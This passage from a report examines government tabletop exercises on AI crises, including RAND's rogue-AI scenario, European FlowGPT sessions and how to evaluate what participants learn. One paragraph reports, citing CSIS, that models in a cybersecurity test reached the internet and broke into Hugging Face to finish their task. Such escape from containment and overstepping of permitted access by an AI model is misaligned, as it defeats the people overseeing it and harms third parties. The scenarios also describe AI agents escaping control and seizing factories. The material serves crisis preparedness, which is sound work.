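- If terrorists did it, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If a rogue AI agent did it, the United States would need China's help quickly, to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

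A government can't easily do all of these at once. Sending the navy towards Taiwan would make it very hard to ask Beijing for deep cooperation on the same day.

Players concluded that the government should invest in faster attribution (establishing who is behind an attack). That is sensible, but officials will rarely be certain in time, so they also need to know how sure they must be before they act. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that either China or a rogue AI carried out the attack, and let *p* be the probability that it was China. Cooperating with China when China is guilty causes 20 units of harm. Mobilising against China when an AI is guilty causes 80, because the AI spreads while two nuclear powers prepare to fight. The expected harm is then 20*p* for cooperating and 80(1 − *p*) for mobilising. These are equal when *p* is 0.8, so mobilising makes sense only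 if officials are more than 80% sure that China did it.

An intelligence update that raises *p* from 50% to 70% would feel important to the players, but it shouldn't change the decision. Two officials who agree about the evidence can still disagree about what to do if they weigh the two mistakes differently. One who thinks the mistakes are equally bad will mobilise whenever *p* is above 50%. A facilitator can reveal the source of such a disagreement by asking each player separately how likely it is that China did this and which mistake would be worse.

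Uncertainty about an attack can make players more hesitant or more aggressive, depending on what they are unsure about. In the cyber crisis games that The Republic of Agora (2025) describes, players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure whether a government was behind the attack. One person quoted there wanted to "stall for time, yet take forceful action". RAND's players were also unsure whether more attacks were coming, and said this kind of uncertainty would make them favour more aggressive and disruptive measures. A storyboard that leaves both questions open will therefore encourage both reactions, so observers should note which doubt a player is responding to.

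The list of suspects may also be too short. According to CSIS, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that models in a cybersecurity test had found a way onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, to complete their assigned task. The models belonged to an American company, and nobody had ordered the attack. None of the three responses above fits such a case, where the most useful first step might be to phone the company. RAND's players recognized the general problem and wanted ways to trace an AI agent's origin or owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

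### Actions that don't depend on the attacker

While they waited for an answer, players looked for actions worth taking whoever was responsible. They named several:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- making plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

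In the RAND sessions, players called a response "no-regret" if the choice didn't depend on who was guilty. They used the term more loosely than capability-based planners do. Officials could still regret isolating a data centre if it held a hospital's records, so the group should ask who uses a system before agreeing to cut it off. Carrying out a plan to neutralise robots could also be very expensive, even though making the plan is cheap.

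Players in every run wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but questioned whether the government could do so on a large scale. They didn't know which machines were most at risk or which infrastructure to unplug first. Lacking a better guide, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors. Players in 1995 were more sceptical. According to Molander and colleagues, they broadly agreed that drastic steps such as shutting down an infrastructure would not work as a defence, and some doubted that anybody could do it in a crisis. The scenarios probably explain some of the difference, since in the 2025 scenario the machines themselves were killing people.

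### The second turn, and what players wanted

A week later in the story, the group learns that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

This change of facts is well chosen because it turns a possible enemy into a necessary partner. After it, players in all four runs said cooperation with China was vital. A group that had recommended military pressure on China in the first turn would have to ask for help from a government it had just threatened. The change is also unrealistically tidy, since a real government might still be arguing about the culprit after a week.

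Because the agents had spread, players had few good moves. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then, so they talked about what they wished the government had built beforehand.

| What players wanted | Runs in which it came up | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fast analysis of AI-enabled attacks, to establish who was responsible | All four | Much of the expertise is in private companies |
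| Targeted shutdown of machines and infrastructure | All four | A compromised machine may ignore the order, and many robots come from foreign companies |
| A way to counterattack the agents | All four | Ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons |
| Backups for systems such as finance, food and health care | All four | The agents may have damaged the existing systems beyond recovery |
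| A back channel to China about rogue AI | All four | Players also wanted to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis |
| Plans for informing and guiding the public | Two | Players disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines |
| Communications that the agents could not have compromised | One | Working with companies and allies depends on them |

The last row is a good reason to run a scenario more than once. Every group planned to coordinate with companies, foreign governments and civil society, but only one pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone network. If RAND had held only the other three sessions, it might have missed this problem. The number of groups that raised an idea reflects how readily it occurs to people, and the rarest idea here may be among the most important.

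Players also asked for playbooks on international cooperation, on shutting down infrastructure without catastrophic effects on residents, and on continuing to develop AI for cyber defence while under attack. They wanted rules of engagement for an opponent that operates in computer networks. They thought they would need to understand something of a rogue agent's psychology, if only to communicate with it.

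### Backcasting

In some sessions, RAND adds a final step called *backcasting*, in which players ask what somebody could have done earlier to prevent the crisis or reduce the damage. It developed from "the day before" in the nuclear exercises. Molander and colleagues explain that "the day before" comes last so that players draw up their agenda while the problems they have just faced are still fresh.

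Elsewhere, "backcasting" usually starts from a good future. RAND (2025) itself, reporting on a June 2024 workshop, describes it as imagining a future people want and working out how to get there. People tend to propose safeguards when they start from a disaster and are more likely to propose things to build when they start from a good future, so an organiser should tell players which version to use.

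Two of the Robot Insurgency sessions used backcasting to discuss shutdown switches for networked machines. Players wondered how the government could work with so many manufacturers, and raised concerns about civil rights and security. A hacker could, for example, use a switch meant to let the government stop every delivery robot in a city. It is better to discuss these problems a year before an attack than during one.

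A facilitator can keep the discussion practical by asking about earlier and earlier points before the crisis. The first question is what an official could have done the day before, with the powers they had. The second is what an agency could have done a month before, with its existing budget. The third is what would have taken a year and a new law. The first question often gets the shortest answers, and they may be the easiest to act on.

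### Who was in the room

RAND's table of participants is worth reading before its findings. With totals added, it looks like this:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
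| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had ever held one of these government posts. Eleven of them played in the fourth run, and the other 6 were among the 39 players in the first three runs. The table combines current and former officials, so it doesn't show how many were serving at the time.

The finding that participants wanted a back channel to China therefore mostly describes policy analysts. It is a little stronger than that because it came up in all four runs, including the one made up entirely of current and former officials. Findings from only one or two runs are harder to use. For example, Smith and colleagues don't say which group thought of secure communications, so it could have been 11 people with government experience or nine junior analysts and three colleagues.

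The officials weren't typical either. RAND looked first for people whose current or last office worked on AI policy, then added agencies that AI might affect, people recommended by other invitees, and policymakers who had shown an interest. They probably take a rogue AI more seriously than the average cabinet would. RAND says participants came from the departments responsible for defence, foreign affairs, the treasury and commerce, and from the intelligence community. It doesn't list the Department of Homeland Security, which may partly explain why players had so little idea which infrastructure to unplug.

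Only one participant in the third run had government experience, while everyone in the fourth did, yet both groups wanted targeted shutdowns, backups and a way to counterattack. Perhaps any sensible person would see these needs, or perhaps the script led everybody to them. The runs don't show which explanation is right. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the options between sessions to sharpen the discussion, which is good teaching practice but makes the four runs harder to compare.

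RAND was open about such limits from the beginning. Millot and colleagues chose their participants deliberately and did not claim that their findings were statistically relevant. They thought they had identified the main schools of thought in Washington, a reasonable goal for this kind of exercise.

### Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift

The same format works for a crisis without an attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at every intellectual task. In turn 1, American intelligence agencies report that China's Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In turn 2, a leading American company crosses a threshold that it claims is AGI and asks for government support.

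Here players had to decide whether a technical claim was true and how valuable it would be to reach AGI first. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Players disagreed partly because they defined AGI differently, which affected how much time they thought was left. A facilitator could save ten minutes by asking players to define AGI at the start.

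*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 players. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, which causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and whether to restrict the models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. A government would also want these for a natural pandemic, so they are a safer investment than measures that help only against viruses designed with AI.

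In these cases, as in Robot Insurgency, the players' advice depends on a judgement that they can't settle in the room, such as who attacked or whether a company's claim is true. Anyone writing a two-turn scenario can borrow this feature. The writer should identify the judgement first, then decide whether turn 2 will settle it or make it harder.

RAND's Rich Girven wrote in October 2025 that the series had held 52 sessions in a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. Sessions last two hours, so each had about 13 players on average. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of simulations.

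RAND also claims more for the games than its after-action reports can support. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* presents them as a way for participants to refine their decision-making in a crisis, which is a claim about training. But RAND ran the Robot Insurgency sessions to answer research questions about the issues, capabilities and playbooks that players identified, and the sessions could have answered those questions without improving anyone's decisions.

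RAND pays for the programme from its own income and from philanthropic gifts. Smith and colleagues list eight donors or advisers on donations, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. RAND states that it initiated the research independently and that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations, and nothing in the published accounts contradicts this. But several of these donors have long worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and the exercise can't settle whether that worry is justified, because its scenario assumes that agents escape. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how a loss of control might come about, and explain that they emphasised it because the potential harm is so large.

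### How a session goes wrong

A facilitator can lead the group without meaning to. A facilitator playing the national security adviser has authority in the story, and players quickly notice which answers the adviser approves of. Someone who has run the scenario several times is especially at risk, because they know which points usually come up and may prompt players to raise them. Writing the main questions beforehand reduces this risk. A notetaker can also mark every idea the facilitator mentioned first, so that nobody later reports it as the players' own.

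A senior participant can do the same thing more quickly. In the second Robot Insurgency run, three current or former principals sat with ten analysts, four of them junior. RAND doesn't report that anyone deferred to the principals, but a junior analyst may well hesitate to contradict someone who has sat on the real committee. The facilitator can have everyone write down the likeliest attacker and a first action before anybody speaks, then call on the least senior player first. In the 1995 exercises, two or three groups usually worked at the same time and compared results after each step, so one forceful person could dominate only one group.

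Some players will dispute the scenario. An engineer may object that an AI agent couldn't take over a factory within a week, and the group can then spend 15 minutes arguing about industrial control systems. The expert should answer once, briefly. The facilitator can then say that the intelligence may be wrong, ask what the group would do if it were right, and have the notetaker record the objection. RAND also limits these arguments with a rule that the world is as it is today unless the scenario specifies a change.

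Some challenges to a scenario's facts are useful. In Two Moonshots, for example, players are supposed to question the company's claim to have built AGI. The facilitator therefore needs to know beforehand which facts players may question and which they must accept.

Players may also want to discuss something that the organisers have ruled out. The Pentagon asked RAND to concentrate on defence in the 1995 exercises, but players kept thinking about how the United States could attack. The designers let them consider decisions about attacking in the crisis turns but limited the final step to defensive policy. This probably worked better than banning the subject entirely.

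Supplying response options in advance can settle the debate before it starts, and this problem is the hardest to avoid because the format depends on those options. Players who have done no preparation can't invent a full set of responses in half an hour, so their fictional staff present some. *run cyber wargame*, practical advice published by The Cipher Brief, recommends that organisers think through the response options beforehand and leave enough ambiguity for a good debate. In turn 1 of Robot Insurgency, the government is already considering military action against suspected states and the shutdown of digital systems, so it is unsurprising that players then discussed both at length.

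RAND's 1995 exercises offer a clearer example. The designers introduced a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a protected core of systems that would keep the country running during an attack. Players liked the idea but couldn't define it. Molander and colleagues summed up their view as "We don't know what it is, but we must have it." One team objected that it was neither feasible nor affordable. The final report recommended a feasibility study, so RAND's own idea became one of the main proposals to come out of the exercises.

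Before showing players the staff's list of options, the facilitator asks each of them to write down one action of their own, and the notetaker collects the slips. This takes about five minutes. The group then gets the list and carries on as usual. If 9 of 12 players wrote "shut down the robots", the organisers can be fairly confident that the idea didn't come from the list, though it might have come from the briefing.

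## The coordination gaps that exercises have exposed

In July 2026, Shamir and colleagues reported on three sessions they ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France using RAND's two-turn format. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for the British government, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Each session had 15 to 20 players, or 45 to 60 officials in all. Most Robot Insurgency players were analysts, so the European sessions are better evidence of what officials think.

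### The FlowGPT sessions

The players acted as a cabinet facing a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model. The state had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the first turn, the government could at least pressure the developer.

In the second turn, a competitor released an *open-weight* model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so the competitor couldn't withdraw it. The model was as capable as FlowGPT and had few safety constraints. Criminals who lost access to FlowGPT could switch to the new model, so restricting FlowGPT would hurt the national developer and do little to stop the attacks. Players who had spent the first turn negotiating with that developer now needed a plan that worked whichever model the criminals used.

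RAND's summary lists seven issues that dominated the discussions, although it gives the number as six. Players argued about when the attacks became a national crisis and whether to act against FlowGPT's developer. Acting meant admitting that the government's oversight had failed and accepting the political and economic consequences of moving against a strategic asset. They couldn't judge the model's risks without relying on the developer's own assessment. They also discussed how to protect critical infrastructure, limit the misuse of open-weight models, work with allies, and use the crisis to secure funding and political support for lasting preparations.

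Six priorities came out of the sessions:

- thresholds, agreed in advance, for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis
- systematic reviews of how exposed critical infrastructure and government systems are to AI-enabled attacks
- independent technical capacity to evaluate the risks of AI models
- practical information for the organisations most at risk
- international arrangements that can start working quickly
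- set procedures for developers to inform the government, with public funding and procurement as leverage

None of these would take a downloaded model away from criminals. The reviews would probably help most in the second turn, because a hospital that has fixed its weak points is safer whichever model the attackers use.

The summary pools the three sessions and reports no differences between countries, though such differences could matter. France has a prominent AI developer, Mistral, whose investors include the state investment bank, so French players may have had a real company in mind when they discussed acting against FlowGPT's developer. If they were much more reluctant than the Dutch, that would reflect French industrial policy more than AI crises in general.

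### Comparing the exercises

Two exercises on broader cyber crises are useful for comparison. ISIS Malaysia's *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia’s security sector* describes a session the think tank held with the US embassy on 22 September, probably in 2025. Officials, regulators and business representatives advised ministers during a fictional four-week campaign of cyberattacks and disinformation at a politically sensitive time.

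The other was a three-day exercise in Bydgoszcz, Poland, hosted by a joint NATO-Ukraine training centre. *AI Is Outpacing NATO’s Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, reports that Ukrainian specialists played the attackers. They caused power cuts, flooding and a banking failure in a fictional country, and spread AI-generated messages to undermine trust in its government. The NATO teams defended infrastructure in two of the three scenarios.

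In the table, "yes" means the published account reports the gap, "partly" means it reports a related problem, and a dash means it reports neither.

| Gap | FlowGPT | Robot Insurgency | ANSSI's Paris exercise | Malaysia | Bydgoszcz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreed threshold for a crisis | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Unclear authority to restrict or shut down a system | Partly | Partly | – | – | – |
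| Dependence on the developer's account | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | – |
| Too little independent technical capacity | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | Partly |
| Slow cross-border contact | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | Yes |
| No plan for public communication | Yes | Yes, in two runs | – | Yes | Partly |

A dash in the table is weak evidence that a gap was absent. Players in Robot Insurgency learned at the start that the attack had killed people, so they had little reason to debate whether it was a crisis. There is also less independent evidence than the table appears to show, because RAND designed the two exercises with the most entries and used the same format for both.

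### Deciding that it is a crisis

In the FlowGPT sessions, players were slow to treat the attacks as a national emergency because they had no threshold for doing so. They spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding to it. This can easily happen when each attack is manageable on its own. A cyber agency can deal with 20 break-ins at small companies, and there may be no obvious point at which the next one needs the cabinet's attention.

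The Malaysian organisers wanted policies that set thresholds for attacks combining disinformation with damage to infrastructure. They suggested a traffic-light system, but said officials would first have to agree which information campaigns threaten national security. In RAND's Viral Uplift exercises, Shenk and colleagues found that players' advice depended partly on where they set the thresholds for escalation and deterrence. Those thresholds concern how to treat an adversary, so a government could settle them and still not know when to convene ministers.

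A usable threshold needs to cover both how widespread the attacks are and how much harm they do. For example, a government could require its cyber agency to call ministers when attacks using the same AI model disrupt three critical sectors within 48 hours, or when one attack stops a hospital from admitting emergency patients. A rule based only on the number of attacks would be triggered by 40 cyber break-ins at shops but not by the loss of a national payment system.

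### Restricting or shutting down a system

Players in both RAND exercises struggled to decide whether to restrict or shut down a system, but the published accounts contain little about legal authority. In the first turn of the FlowGPT sessions, political consequences were the obstacle. In the second turn, the rival model's developer could no longer withdraw it, even if the government ordered it.

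Smith and colleagues report that players in Robot Insurgency doubted that a large-scale shutdown was possible. The players also expected their emergency measures to have serious social and economic side effects that they couldn't estimate. Expecting such side effects would make any official hesitate, even one with a clear legal power to act.

Notetakers should therefore record why a group hesitated. "We can't shut it down" might mean that no law allows it, that nobody has the technical means, or that ministers are unwilling to do it. A new law would help only with the first problem. If notetakers write only "authority unclear", a government could spend a year drafting a law that its ministers will be afraid to use.

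### Relying on the developer

Players in the FlowGPT sessions had no independent evaluations, so they relied on risk assessments that the developer provided voluntarily and that might have been biased. This made it hard to decide how drastic the response should be. Warning banks may be enough for a model that can only speed up ordinary fraud, but the cabinet may want to immediately restrict one that can find unknown flaws in power stations.

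Players in Robot Insurgency faced a similar problem involving more companies. They thought the government would have to learn what the AI was doing from the owners or operators of affected networks, and would probably need AI companies to help it understand that information. In ANSSI's exercise in Paris, an AI supplier's customers also depended on what the supplier disclosed, though most of these customers were companies.

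Getting information from a developer and being able to judge it are different problems. A ministry could receive all of FlowGPT's logs within an hour but have nobody who can interpret them, or it could have 20 good engineers to whom the developer denies access to the model. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, recommend that governments expand both their pool of AI expertise and their access.

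FlowGPT players also had no baseline assessment of which systems were most exposed to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. The developer couldn't have filled this gap, because it doesn't know which hospitals still run old software.

### Reaching other countries and the public

Players in the FlowGPT sessions found that international negotiations moved too slowly for the crisis. They also struggled to decide whether to share threat intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. Sharing it widely would let more countries defend themselves but could reveal how the government had obtained it.

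In Bydgoszcz, some participants joined remotely from their home countries, and the teams had trouble coordinating across time zones. This is better evidence than a discussion usually provides, because people were trying to work together and faced real delays. Lt. Col. Yvonne Rotter of the German armed forces also thought coordination fell short within governments. FDD quotes her as saying that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other".

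On public communication, FlowGPT players preferred giving specific advice to the organisations most at risk over issuing a general warning or saying nothing. For example, a message might tell hospital IT departments to disconnect a particular remote-access tool before 18:00. Nobody tested such a message on a hospital, so the preference is only the officials' judgement. In Robot Insurgency, players disagreed about what civilians should do, which would have made any single message hard to write.

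### Which gaps are specific to AI

The Malaysian exercise is useful here because most of its findings would make sense without any AI. Its theme was AI, and the admiral who opened it cited the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, as AI-based ransomware. In fact, the attackers were a criminal gang that got in with a stolen password. The weaknesses that ISIS Malaysia reported were also familiar ones:

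- Participants mostly responded for their own agencies and didn't seek help from others.
- They ordered investigations, but were unsure what to do once these had finished. Some asked whether the results should go through the attorney general's office before the government blamed anyone.
- Referring problems up to the National Security Council seemed insufficient on its own, because agencies appeared to lack shared systems and joint procedures.
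- The government needed to speak to the public faster.

The organisers also warn that agencies usually take days or weeks to coordinate, while AI-enabled attacks can spread within hours. The warning is plausible, but a session that fitted four fictional weeks into less than a day couldn't measure how long agencies take. Officials would be slow in an ordinary cyber crisis too, though AI can make the delay more harmful.

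One way to tell whether a gap is specific to AI is to replace the AI in the storyboard with something ordinary and see whether officials would still struggle to make the same decision. If the criminals in the FlowGPT scenario had used a conventional hacking tool, ministers would still need a threshold for calling it a crisis, a way to reach other countries and a plan for informing hospitals. These gaps therefore belong to cyber crises in general. Having to act against a company that the state has funded isn't new either, since governments that rescued banks have faced the same problem.

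Governments seem to rely more on the developer of an AI model like FlowGPT than on the maker of a conventional hacking tool. Their analysts can often get a copy of a hacking tool and take it apart without its maker's help. But FlowGPT ran on its developer's computers, and nobody could work out everything it could do by reading its code. Government evaluators would need access to the model, computing power and time to test it.

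The open-weight rival poses a partly familiar problem. In 2017 hackers used EternalBlue, a leaked American hacking tool that nobody could withdraw, but Microsoft had already issued a patch for the flaw it exploited. A model that keeps finding new flaws is harder to defend against, because fixing one leaves the others open. AI also makes it harder to tell an attack from a malfunction, as ANSSI's participants pointed out.

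The empty cells for Malaysia don't prove any of this, because the published account of its exercise mentions no AI company whose claims the players had to trust, so they had little chance to discover that they depended on one. Organisers could test the distinction properly by giving one group the FlowGPT storyboard and another the version with a conventional hacking tool.

### Real gaps and apparent ones

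Players may describe a gap that doesn't exist outside the exercise, because they don't know about a law or plan or because the person who does wasn't invited. The FlowGPT summary states that "national agencies lacked a baseline assessment" of their exposure to AI-enabled attacks. That was true for the fictional cabinet, but players in a two-turn game couldn't check whether the real agencies had one.

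Players may also be repeating issues written into the storyboard. The FlowGPT script included a developer with state backing, no trustworthy way to evaluate its model, and an open-weight rival in the second turn, so it is unsurprising that all three were among the dominant issues. The time players lost debating whether they faced a crisis is more informative, because a group with an agreed threshold for a crisis could have settled the question quickly.

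The organisers also had views of their own. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which Shamir co-wrote, had already argued that Europe needs a preparedness plan. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped to develop the sessions, already does the kind of independent AI model evaluation that some players wanted more of. The organisers may well be right on both points, but they would probably have noticed evidence for these views more readily than evidence against them. The RAND Europe report also describes awareness of advanced AI as uneven across European governments, which is a good reason to check what officials say is missing.

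The Malaysian report offers two explanations for why agencies kept to themselves. Players may have wanted to stay in role, or the agencies may actually lack relationships, partnerships or protocols. The facilitators had said at the start that coordination was welcome, and the admiral had warned that "silos are fatal", so the players had little reason to think cooperation was against the rules.

A complete lack of protocols is unlikely, though, because Malaysia has a national cyber crisis management plan and a 2024 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. The organisers could have learned more in five minutes by asking each participant to write down the name and phone number of someone they would call at each of two other agencies. Participants who could do this probably kept to themselves because of the role-play, while those who couldn't had a real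 coordination problem despite the national plan.

The finding about investigations is also doubtful. Groups ordered investigations in the first phase and abandoned them in the second. The organisers partly blame their own situation reports, which didn't reflect what players had done. Officials who never receive the results of an investigation will seem unsure what to do with them. The question about the attorney general's office is more promising, because a lawyer can look up the answer.

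#### Checking laws and plans

Organisers can check each reported gap in the weeks after a session:

1. They rewrite the gap as a claim that a document could disprove. "Authority is unclear" is too vague, but "no French minister can order a developer to suspend a model" is specific enough.
2. They search the laws, crisis plans, contracts and agreements with other countries, and note the relevant passage and any expiry date.
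3. They ask the office that holds the power how it would use it and how long that would take. It is best to ask someone who wasn't at the session.
4. They reread the storyboard to see whether the script itself ruled the solution out.

If the power exists and officials could use it in time, the players didn't know about it and need training. If it exists but takes three weeks to use, the plan needs work. The gap counts as a missing power only if the search finds nothing and the responsible office confirms this.

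After its war game with members of Congress, CSIS called for stronger links between federal warnings and local defence. The United States has a law on sharing cybersecurity information, but Congress has repeatedly extended it for short periods, so it could be in force during an exercise but expire before a crisis. CSIS wants a lasting renewal.

In Europe, a check of this kind would change several of the FlowGPT findings. According to Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Announces New Action Plan to Confront Cybersecurity Challenges*, the Commission maintains in its 2026 action plan on AI and cybersecurity that the EU's existing legal framework can manage these risks. The plan names the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2, a directive on network security. The Commission proposed all three, so its confidence isn't surprising, but they do contain powers that a national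 cabinet might overlook. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic's Mythos* argues that the AI Act gives the EU options the UK lacks for dealing with a dangerous model.

France also has a centre, called C4, for coordinating the response to a cyber crisis. It brings together the cybersecurity agency, the military cyber command, the defence procurement agency, the foreign and domestic intelligence services, and the foreign ministry (ANSSI, 2026).

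The table applies the check to four things that a player in the FlowGPT sessions might have said.

| Claim | What the check finds | What is left of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can make the developer withdraw the model" | Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to request this under the AI Act and fine a developer that refuses | National ministers need a fast route to the Commission, and no order can recall downloaded copies |
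| "There is no threshold" | NIS2 defines a large-scale incident as one that exceeds a country's capacity to respond, or significantly affects at least two member states | Officials may not know in the first hours whether the attacks meet the definition |
| "No body brings the agencies together" | France has C4 | The economy ministry, which might speak for the developer, isn't among the listed members |
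| "We can't evaluate the model ourselves" | The EU has announced a €9 million tender for outside evaluations | Evaluators still need access to the model, and may not be available at short notice |

The first claim was more accurate when RAND held the sessions, because the Commission's enforcement powers took effect a month after RAND's report came out. The next two claims become much narrower. A specific request, such as asking for the economy ministry to join C4's meetings in an AI crisis, could get an answer within a week, while a general request for "better coordination" may lead to another committee.

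The claim about technical capacity has the strongest support from documents. The Council of the EU admits in a text on the action plan that access to advanced AI capabilities often depends on "non-transparent, foreign-led processes". In *Getting frontier access*, Grimm urges Germany to copy the British institute's flexible hiring and better pay. Neither source relies on what players said in the sessions, so they add some independent support.

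Researchers can also find gaps without an exercise, by searching official documents. Mengesha and colleagues looked at who in the British government is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require across departments. They found roles for the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, but no one named as responsible for the task.

Some crisis plans are secret, so a think tank may report a gap that an official with the right clearance knows isn't there. A plan can also look complete on paper and fail early in a crisis. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) finds coordination failures between the responsible organisations in two real incidents involving AI agents, so these gaps aren't confined to exercises.

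Organisers can also give players what they lacked and run the scenario again. Smith and colleagues suggest doing this with Robot Insurgency, by giving players a way to identify the attacker quickly or a ready-made playbook to criticise. The same approach would work for FlowGPT. If groups with an agreed threshold still take half an hour to decide whether they face a national crisis, the lack of a threshold didn't cause the delay.

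## Measuring what participants learned

Rerunning a scenario with an agreed threshold or a finished playbook tests the plan, but organisers have to measure the participants to find out whether they learned anything. Training specialists often use Kirkpatrick's model, which separates four levels of evidence. The last column of the table shows how each level could apply to the New York exercise.

| Level | Question | Possible evidence |
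|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Did participants value the session? | A feedback form as they leave |
| Learning | Do they know more? | The same questions about reporting rules before and after |
| Behaviour | Do they make better decisions? | Whether they ask which other sites run the agent, in a new scenario and later at work |
| Results | Does the organisation respond better? | How soon the office gets a warning out in its next real incident |

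Good results at one level of evaluation don't guarantee good results at the next. Officials can enjoy a session and learn nothing, or learn the reporting rules and then forget them under pressure from a minister.

The levels are also easy to mislabel. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disaster preparedness knowledge and experiences among nurses*, report success at all four levels for a one-day tabletop competition among 90 Chinese nurses. For learning, they asked the nurses to rate their own knowledge from 1 to 5. For behaviour, they asked what the nurses thought of the teaching, because they couldn't observe the nurses at work. For results, they counted activities the nurses' hospitals organised in 2025, including more than 220 for public education. The ethics committee approved the study only on 31 July 2025, so some of those activities may have come before the exercise. The nurses clearly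 liked the competition, but the study shows little beyond that.

### What the AI exercises measured

The published AI exercises mostly report themes from notes, which don't directly measure any of the four levels. If a group in *Robot Insurgency* asked for a back channel to China, its members may have learned in the session that they needed one or arrived with that opinion. Shamir and colleagues list the issues and priorities that came up among European officials, but their summary gives no measure of what the officials learned. The claim that *Intelligence Rising* makes players humbler about planning rests on the facilitators' impressions.

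Themes are enough for research, but they can't support a claim about training. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends once they have enough runs of a scenario, but they want to judge which policies are best. Even after a hundred runs, they could still not know whether players left better prepared than they arrived.

Measuring learning would take a few extra minutes per session. Shenk and colleagues had 119 players in their ten Viral Uplift exercises, more than most of the health studies below. With two short questionnaires, they could have run a respectable study of what those players learned.

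### Knowledge and confidence in health emergencies

Hospitals and health agencies have studied their exercises for much longer, though often not very well. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) found 15 relevant studies, ten of which described a single exercise. Only six studies gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria.

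Many evaluations record only participants' reactions. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that after national pandemic tabletop exercises, more than 85% of participants in Mongolia and the Cook Islands agreed that they were better prepared. They may have been, but their agreement alone doesn't show it.

Studies that test knowledge have mixed results. In *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise*, Sena, Forde and colleagues (2021) gave American junior doctors eight multiple-choice questions before a two-hour tabletop exercise and eight different ones afterwards. The average score rose only from 63% to 64%, but the doctors' confidence that they could handle a disaster rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale. Everyone who answered the second survey called the exercise an effective way to teach.

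The study doesn't show that the doctors learned nothing, because only 13 people completed the second survey, some of the 22 who completed the first may not have attended, and the new questions may have been harder. According to the study, it is also possible that only one or two people in each group practised sorting patients by urgency while the others did something else. The same thing can happen in a ministry exercise if one lawyer looks up the statute while the rest of the group watches.

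*Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management* (Delbene, Mezini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 studies, some of them more encouraging. In an eight-hour course that Scott and colleagues ran for 39 medical students and health workers, scores on a knowledge test rose from about 51% to 77%. Participants' ratings of their own knowledge also rose, from 49 to 79 out of 100, so their added confidence was at least partly justified.

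Mirzaei and colleagues compared two ways of teaching 74 nurses in Iran. Half had eight hours of lectures, and the other half had the same lectures plus a two-hour tabletop exercise about an earthquake. Both groups improved, but the tabletop group improved more and was still ahead a month later. This is some of the best evidence in this report for tabletop exercises as training, but the tabletop group also had two more hours of teaching. A fairer comparison would have given the lecture-only group two more hours of lectures.

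*Evaluating the effectiveness of disaster nursing programs based on Bloom's taxonomy* (Lee and Kim, 2026) provides the broadest figures, combining 18 studies that had control groups. It measures effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 1 means the average participant scored higher than about 84% of the untrained group.

| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 1.12 | 0.48 to 1.77 |
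| Knowledge | 0.92 | −0.30 to 2.14 |
| Attitudes and confidence | 0.86 | 0.21 to 1.51 |

The estimated effect on knowledge is slightly larger than the effect on confidence, but it is much less certain, and only its interval includes zero. This doesn't show that training raises confidence but not knowledge. Results also varied so much between studies that an average doesn't mean much. Fourteen of the 18 studies trained nursing students, most followed them only briefly, and only a few used a tabletop exercise, so they offer only indirect evidence about training civil servants for an AI crisis.

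### When confidence outruns competence

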